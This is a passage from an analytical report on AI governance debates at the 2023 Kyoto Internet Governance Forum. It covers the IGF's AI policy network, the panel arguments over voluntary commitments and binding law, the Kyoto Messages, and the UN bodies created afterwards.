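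The first of the chapter's two cases comes from southern Malawi. An aid programme, UBALE, had collected data on households, their livelihoods and the shocks they faced. Researchers used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, to predict which households would be short of food, so that aid could go to them. The best predictors were where a household lived and how well off it said it was.

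This is a sensible use of AI, but the network concluded too much from it. The report gives no accuracy figure for the forecasts and does not show that an aid agency used them to help anyone. If location and a household's own account of its welfare were the best predictors, a map and a short survey might have provided much of the same information. The network nevertheless concluded that AI has a significant role in transforming food systems, and went on to discuss precision farming, which the Malawi study did not test. It was more persuasive in warning that precision farming could leave small farms behind large ones that grow a single crop, or make them dependent on unfavourable contracts with technology firms.

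The Indian case is weaker because the report barely explains what AI does in it. The report describes two government apps, India Quake for earthquakes and Sagar Vani for safety at sea, and lists the channels through which they send warnings, from text messages to radio. It mentions AI and historical earthquake data but does not describe a model, its predictions or its error rate. It calls India Quake an early warning system, yet mostly describes it as telling people about earthquakes that have already happened, which would not require AI.

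### The panel of 11 October

The network had 90 minutes in the main hall to discuss how to put the report into practice. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, who had co-written the report, moderated. Sipinen was on the panel, and Shamira Ahmed, who had led the environmental chapter, moderated online, so the session was more like a launch than an independent review.

The two records of the session are a fair guide to what speakers argued, but not to their exact words. The official session report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states that its text came partly from a Digital Watch tool. Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which an AI system produced from the recording, carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. It gets the network's name wrong in two ways and credits the written report with an example about AI training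 in Finland that the written report does not contain. Because the official session report draws on the Digital Watch summary, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

Nobuhisa Nishigata of the Japanese government had joined the network months earlier as a link to the host country. According to the official report, he suggested that the network's work, especially on interoperability, could bring Global South perspectives into the G7's work. The machine-generated summary omits this suggestion but has him saying that the G7 had not discussed AI policy from that angle.

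Owen Larter of Microsoft praised open-source AI but proposed a compromise in which companies would give people access to advanced models without releasing sensitive model weights. At the high-level panel, Google had been cautious about sharing and Meta enthusiastic, and Larter's proposal was closer to Google's position. Withholding the weights would reduce the risk of misuse, but a university that can only use a model through Microsoft's service depends on Microsoft's prices and terms, and cannot freely modify the model for local needs. The network's environmental chapter had called for AI models to be among the resources that countries share.

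Sarayu Natarajan, founder of the Aapti Institute, talked about the people who label training data for AI systems. Many of them work in the Global South, but the Western companies that buy the labels usually define the categories, including those for language, gender and race. Bias can therefore enter through the way companies organise the work, even if the labellers follow their instructions exactly. The 2023 report mentions this workforce only briefly, and its advice on diverse datasets would not by itself give labellers any say over the categories.

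José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, who founded the Brazilian research group LAPIN, said that biometric surveillance was automating and speeding up the racism in Brazil's criminal justice system. Brazilian civil society groups wanted to ban some systems outright. A ban goes further than the network's audits, which make sense only if a fairer version of the system would be acceptable. He also connected AI to mining, and was concerned about technology leaders' interest in Bolivia's lithium and the harm that illegal gold miners had done to an Indigenous people in the Amazon. He wanted countries of the Global South to pursue their interests through the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

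Xing Li of Tsinghua University thought AI governance could learn from internet governance, which relies on the IETF for technical standards and ICANN for names and numbers, and had become less centred on the United States. He also wanted regulators to leave researchers room to experiment. His comparison with the internet is limited because networks have a strong reason to follow the internet's basic standards, since they can't exchange traffic with other networks otherwise, while an AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still have a working product.

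The session ended with a call for a global AI education programme open to everyone, including children. It also called for more accountability throughout the AI supply chain and better evaluation of AI-generated content, including in the Hiroshima AI Process. Both calls were milder than the report, since neither repeated its demands for compulsory assessments and environmental reporting.

### The network since Kyoto

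The network's 2024 brief covered liability, the environmental effects of generative AI, interoperability and labour, according to the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). Liability and labour were new main subjects, and they filled gaps in the first report about who should answer for harm that AI causes and about the conditions of workers like those Natarajan had described. Race and gender no longer had a chapter of their own.

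In 2025 the network asked to become a permanent, year-round AI track within the IGF, with consistent resources, because it had a mandate for only one year at a time and no dedicated budget for carrying out its proposals. It also proposed two regional leads for each part of the world and yearly figures on who actually contributes. At its session in Norway that June, participants said that trust in AI must come from measures such as regulatory enforcement and ways to obtain redress, not from voluntary compliance (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance*, 2025).

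The network is still active. The forum's advisory group approved it as one of four policy networks for 2026 after reviewing more than 60 proposals, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026*. The IGF secretariat had warned that it could realistically support only four such activities, according to a forum planning document. The approval was for the 2026 programme, not the permanent track the network had wanted. The forum expected the four networks to begin substantive work in early August, about four months before the meeting in Nairobi.

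## What did other participants argue, and what did the Kyoto Messages record?

Outside the high-level panel, speakers in Kyoto disagreed mainly about how much voluntary commitments could achieve before AI needed binding law. A US official and OpenAI defended voluntary commitments as a first step. Speakers from a standards body, the European Commission and the Council of Europe thought law was needed as well. The Kyoto IGF Messages mildly favoured regulation but left out several of the most contentious subjects. The UN has since created two bodies on AI and made the IGF permanent, but there is little evidence that Kyoto influenced either decision.

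### The Main Session on AI

Members of the forum's advisory group organised a Main Session called "The AI We Want" on the afternoon of 10 October. Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, and Christian Gmelin of GIZ, Germany's development agency, moderated. The session took audience questions, unlike the high-level panel.

The organisers had ambitious plans. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out two questions for the speakers:

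1. How could the IGF act as the intermediary in creating a global framework for AI, and help to equip the organisations that would implement it and check compliance?
2. What measures would put global AI policy into effect, and how should they work?

The organisers also argued that a binding agreement would protect people's rights better. None of the five speakers took up the idea that the IGF might broker one.

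Seth Center, the US State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology, argued for voluntary commitments. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI that We Want* (2023), he said that the United States had taken decades to regulate electricity and could not wait that long with AI. He said that commitments from companies let governments act at once, as "a bridge to something harder", and that a company that broke its word would damage its reputation. Center accepted that commitments work only if someone can measure what companies have done, and said that binding law has the same problem. It does, but a regulator with legal powers can at least demand the information it needs.

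An audience member doubted that the world could agree on AI after failing to agree on data. Center replied with a list of safeguards that he thought almost everyone would accept, including internal and external testing, protection of model weights, third-party audits and public reports on what models can do. The list was close to the commitments that leading AI companies had given the White House that summer, so it's weak evidence of a worldwide consensus. He also said that global enforcement might be "a bridge too far".

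James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy, began with what the company did not know, such as where its tools worked badly in particular languages. OpenAI published "system cards" describing its models' limits and invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. He wanted the IGF and other international institutions to help agree on common benchmarks for measuring progress. He also said OpenAI had to deal with present harms and prepare for long-term dangers to humanity, rather than choose between them.

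Clara Neppel of IEEE, a large association of engineers that writes technical standards, argued that self-regulation has limits. She said that maintaining human rights and the rule of law is not the business of private companies, and that democratic processes must decide on some red lines. For high-risk uses she wanted independent bodies to do the checking, since a company that certifies itself has different incentives. She also had good reasons to favour voluntary standards. IEEE had developed a method for turning a community's values into technical requirements, and a UNICEF project had used it to redesign an opaque system for finding talented young people in Africa, giving them more control. Vienna was piloting IEEE's ethics certification because it wanted citizens to trust its services.

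Arisa Ema, who had moderated the high-level panel the day before, said responsibility is hard to assign because, in Japan, a start-up might build a service on an American model and another company might sell that service without the user knowing who made the model. She said non-binding guidelines work well in Japan because companies there care about their reputation, but that this might not be true elsewhere. The same doubt applies to the G7 code, which relies on reputation in every country.

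Thobekile Matimbe of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, said that Africa lacked even the basic rules. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had urged states to write laws and policies to protect rights when AI is used, but Matimbe said that states had not kept up. She said that data protection laws barely covered automated decisions and that surveillance of human rights defenders was a major concern. She also wanted remedies for people whom the technology harms.

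Hairston gave weak answers to two questions from the audience. A questioner from a Canadian university asked about labour standards for workers in the Global South who help make AI. Hairston said that existing protections should apply and that companies should be vigilant, but made no commitment on pay or conditions. Another participant asked whether OpenAI had an emergency shutdown procedure. Hairston said it could turn its tools off by geography, which would cut off users in a country, and offered to discuss the matter later. He did not address stopping a dangerous model inside the company.

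Gmelin asked whether AI needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Center thought the comparison imperfect, because private companies build most AI and verification would be quite different. He added that the world had taken 12 years after 1945 to set up the agency. He also wanted scientists in different countries to develop shared assessments of risk. Neppel preferred an independent panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to advise governments on where they needed new rules.

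### Voluntary codes and binding law

In her opening statement on 9 October, Věra Jourová of the European Commission described the G7 code as a bridge until regulation was in place and said the EU's AI Act would give the principles legal force, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Statements from Stakeholders* (2023). Center also used the bridge metaphor the next day, but the United States had only the prospect of a law, while the AI Act was close to completion. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

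Thomas Schneider chaired talks on a binding AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. He moderated a session on 8 October, where the council's deputy head, Bjørn Berge, said that Japan, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Israel were taking part and that four Latin American countries had joined that week. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023), Schneider said that getting governments to commit to rules was the easy part and that companies were harder, because countries have such different ways of making the private sector respect human rights.

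This was contentious. At his session, Francesca Rossi of IBM supported regulating AI's uses and said that her company's ethics board could refuse a contract even if business teams objected. That sounds stronger than a purely advisory board, but IBM can change the board's powers at any time. Merve Hickok of CAIDP wanted the rules that bind governments to cover companies too, and warned against letting companies decide in private how governments should regulate them.

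The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Each country can either apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or address the risks from companies another way. This choice made it easier for countries with different systems to sign, but it left national governments to resolve much of Schneider's difficulty.

Members of parliament took more definite positions than the Main Session did. More than 70 of them, from 38 countries, took part in a separate track, and their joint statement appears in the Internet Governance Forum's final summary. They called for a strong legislative and regulatory framework for digital technology, welcomed the EU's work on the AI Act, and supported "sandboxes", controlled settings for developing and testing AI legislation. They also warned that AI could widen digital divides because some regions and cultures have too little data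 of their own.

### Complaints about who was represented

At the closing ceremony on 12 October, Terezinha Alves Brito, a lawyer and researcher from Brazil, said that the forum had lacked diversity of people, stakeholders and perspectives. Brito attended as a youth fellow and did not speak for the Brazilian government. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Closing Ceremony* (2023), Brito could not have afforded to attend without the fellowship, and called for more diversity of gender, race, social class, origin, culture and age. The complaint was about internet governance as a whole, including AI.

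Preliminary figures in the Internet Governance Forum's draft summary support some of this. Of the participants, 7% came from Latin America and the Caribbean, 38% were women and only 18% were under 30. The figures don't cover race or class. Matimbe told the Main Session that visa problems had kept several of her colleagues away, and young participants also mentioned visa rejections in a separate set of messages. Travel funding, such as the fellowship that paid for Brito's trip, would not have solved that problem.

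Cedric Frolick, a South African member of parliament, applied the complaint to AI at the same ceremony. He called the Hiroshima AI Process important and necessary, but warned of a new divide in digital governance between the G7 and other countries. He regretted the absence of G7 legislators from the parliamentary track, and of BRICS governments that could have debated with them. Japan had used Kyoto to hear from countries outside the G7, but Frolick argued that this fell short of working out the rules with them.

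### How the forum compiled the Messages

The Kyoto IGF Messages were the forum's attempt to condense more than 300 sessions into one document for decision-makers. The process had four steps:

1. Organisers chose the key takeaways from their own sessions. The form for the Main Session gave them two hours after it ended.
2. The IGF secretariat selected and edited the material into draft messages.
3. The secretariat published the draft for public comment until 31 October, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Outputs* (2023).
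4. It then attached the final messages to the forum's summary.

The Internet Governance Forum's *Kyoto IGF Messages* (2023) is, according to its disclaimer, a summary of points raised at the meeting, and its views do not necessarily reflect those of the UN Secretariat. Nobody voted on the text and governments did not negotiate it, so a message shows that someone made a point and that the secretariat thought it worth keeping, but not how many people agreed.

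The Main Session's takeaways probably left out a good deal of the discussion. They covered inclusivity, standards and certification, and adaptable governance, but omitted the disagreement over voluntary commitments and the questions about labour and emergency shutdown.

One message in the cybersecurity chapter of the Kyoto Messages seems to have come from text that the organisers wrote before the session. Their description of the session's goals included having "the right institutions in place to translate them into binding standards and regulations". The message uses almost the same words, with "emerging technologies" in place of AI. It is the document's most direct support for binding rules on new technology, but it may reflect the organisers' hopes more than the speakers' conclusions.

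### The 15 messages on AI

**Global cooperation.** The chapter on AI begins with three messages about who should take part. One calls for balancing high-level talks and selected expert groups with discussions open to everyone, the closest the chapter comes to Frolick's criticism. Another calls for AI forums to work together so that policies don't conflict, and for governments in the Global South to pay more attention to safe AI, building on internet access, digital skills and cybersecurity. It does not call for richer countries to fund this work. The third calls for discussion to draw on everyone's experience, including that of non-experts.

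The five messages on governance are the most relevant to the G7. The first calls for AI that respects human rights, democratic values, the rule of law and privacy. The second credits the Hiroshima AI Process with helping to make "considerable progress" on principles, then says it is time to put AI governance into operation. The third calls for practical measures that countries can adapt to local conditions. The fourth says that codes of conduct and self-assessment are important but regulation is "also necessary", and that there is an urgent need to clarify who is responsible for what as developers build and release AI. The fifth calls for stronger oversight and for tracking whether existing AI policies work.

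The chapter names only one AI initiative, the Hiroshima process. It omits the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, though both were closer to establishing binding rules. The fourth message still clearly departs from the G7's voluntary approach, but it doesn't specify what governments should regulate or whether they should do so nationally or together.

Three messages on human rights and development cover AI's potential to help or harm poorer and marginalised people. AI could connect people but also worsen discrimination. It could speed up progress on the UN's development goals if "harnessed safely and responsibly", a phrase Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU had used in her opening statement. But people should not get carried away by its promise. Developers should involve people from diverse backgrounds, and everyone needs a shared understanding of AI terms. At the Main Session, Neppel had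 said that transparency, for example, can mean something completely different to a developer and to a user.

The last four messages, on generative AI, call on policymakers to give priority to the technology's effects on human rights and democracy, involve vulnerable groups in decisions, protect the truth, and speed up work on detecting and labelling AI-generated content. The message on labels, like the earlier one on responsibilities, closely follows what Denise Wong of Singapore had told the high-level panel. The message on truth warns that disinformation can "obscure or change perceived reality". Maria Ressa had used nearly the same words in her keynote, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023). Her demand that companies stop surveillance for profit is missing.

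### What the AI chapter leaves out

The chapter also omits the dispute over openly released models, the labour of data labellers, and catastrophic risk. Some of the Messages' seven other chapters cover related subjects.

| Subject | Who raised it in Kyoto | Nearest passage in the other chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance for profit | Ressa | Privacy rules for private surveillance in public spaces, and accountability for surveillance companies |
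| Openly released AI models | Clegg, Walker and Larter | None |
| Data-labelling labour | Natarajan, and a questioner at the Main Session | Companies should check their supply chains for human rights problems, including when they develop AI |
| Catastrophic risk | Clegg, Hairston and Frolick, briefly | None, though the cybersecurity chapter supports human control of AI used for security |

The Kyoto Messages' passage on private surveillance concerns public spaces, not the online business Ressa objected to. The Messages better reflect her call to defend journalism, since the human rights chapter includes a request for more work to strengthen independent media. The passage on supply chains could cover data labellers, but it doesn't mention workers, pay or conditions.

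The Kyoto Messages fairly reflected the main AI debates in leaving out catastrophic risk. Few speakers raised it, and some of those who did wanted it to get less attention. Frolick denied that AI was an existential threat and said climate change was the greater danger. Ivana Bartoletti, who had co-written a Council of Europe study on bias in AI, told Schneider's session that alarmist appeals were distracting people from known harms. It is harder to defend the Messages for leaving out open models, because Meta, Google and Microsoft had all discussed them on stage and they affect whether poorer countries can build their own systems.

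The Messages are firmer on the environment than on AI. They call for governments to require responsible production and disposal of electronic devices, with penalties for companies that don't comply. They call on AI developers to take the environment and climate into account. They also recommend support for sustainable local AI ecosystems and careful, transparent evaluation of AI's environmental efficiency. They do not call for the mandatory reporting that the forum's AI network had wanted.

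### What the UN did next

Before the Kyoto forum, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI in a June 2023 policy brief, as his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained at a session (Internet Governance Forum, *AI Regulation and Governance at the Multilateral Level*, 2023).

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It committed them to create two bodies:

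- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other participants together to discuss policy.

The Compact also promised to help developing countries build AI skills and capacity, and called on companies to identify AI-generated material through labels, watermarks and similar methods. Like the IGF, the two new bodies cannot make binding rules.

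In August 2025, the General Assembly set the panel's size at 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, and scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Center had told the Main Session that the world needed scientific networks spanning many countries, but the US administration had since changed, and the United States voted against the appointments.

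The panel resembles what Neppel had asked for, and the Compact's passage on labels resembles the Kyoto message, but neither resemblance is good evidence of influence. Others had already compared AI with climate science, the G7 was working on labels before the forum met, and the Compact does not cite the Kyoto Messages.

The Main Session's organisers wanted to identify one central place for AI policy and suggested the IGF as the intermediary. Governments instead created a separate dialogue for AI in the Compact, while recognising the IGF as the main place to discuss internet governance.

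The IGF did better in WSIS+20, the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, at the end of which the General Assembly made the forum permanent. The Kyoto Messages had also called for adequate funding, which permanent status alone does not provide. The secretariat warned that it could support only four networks and similar activities in 2026, which suggests that money and staff are still short.
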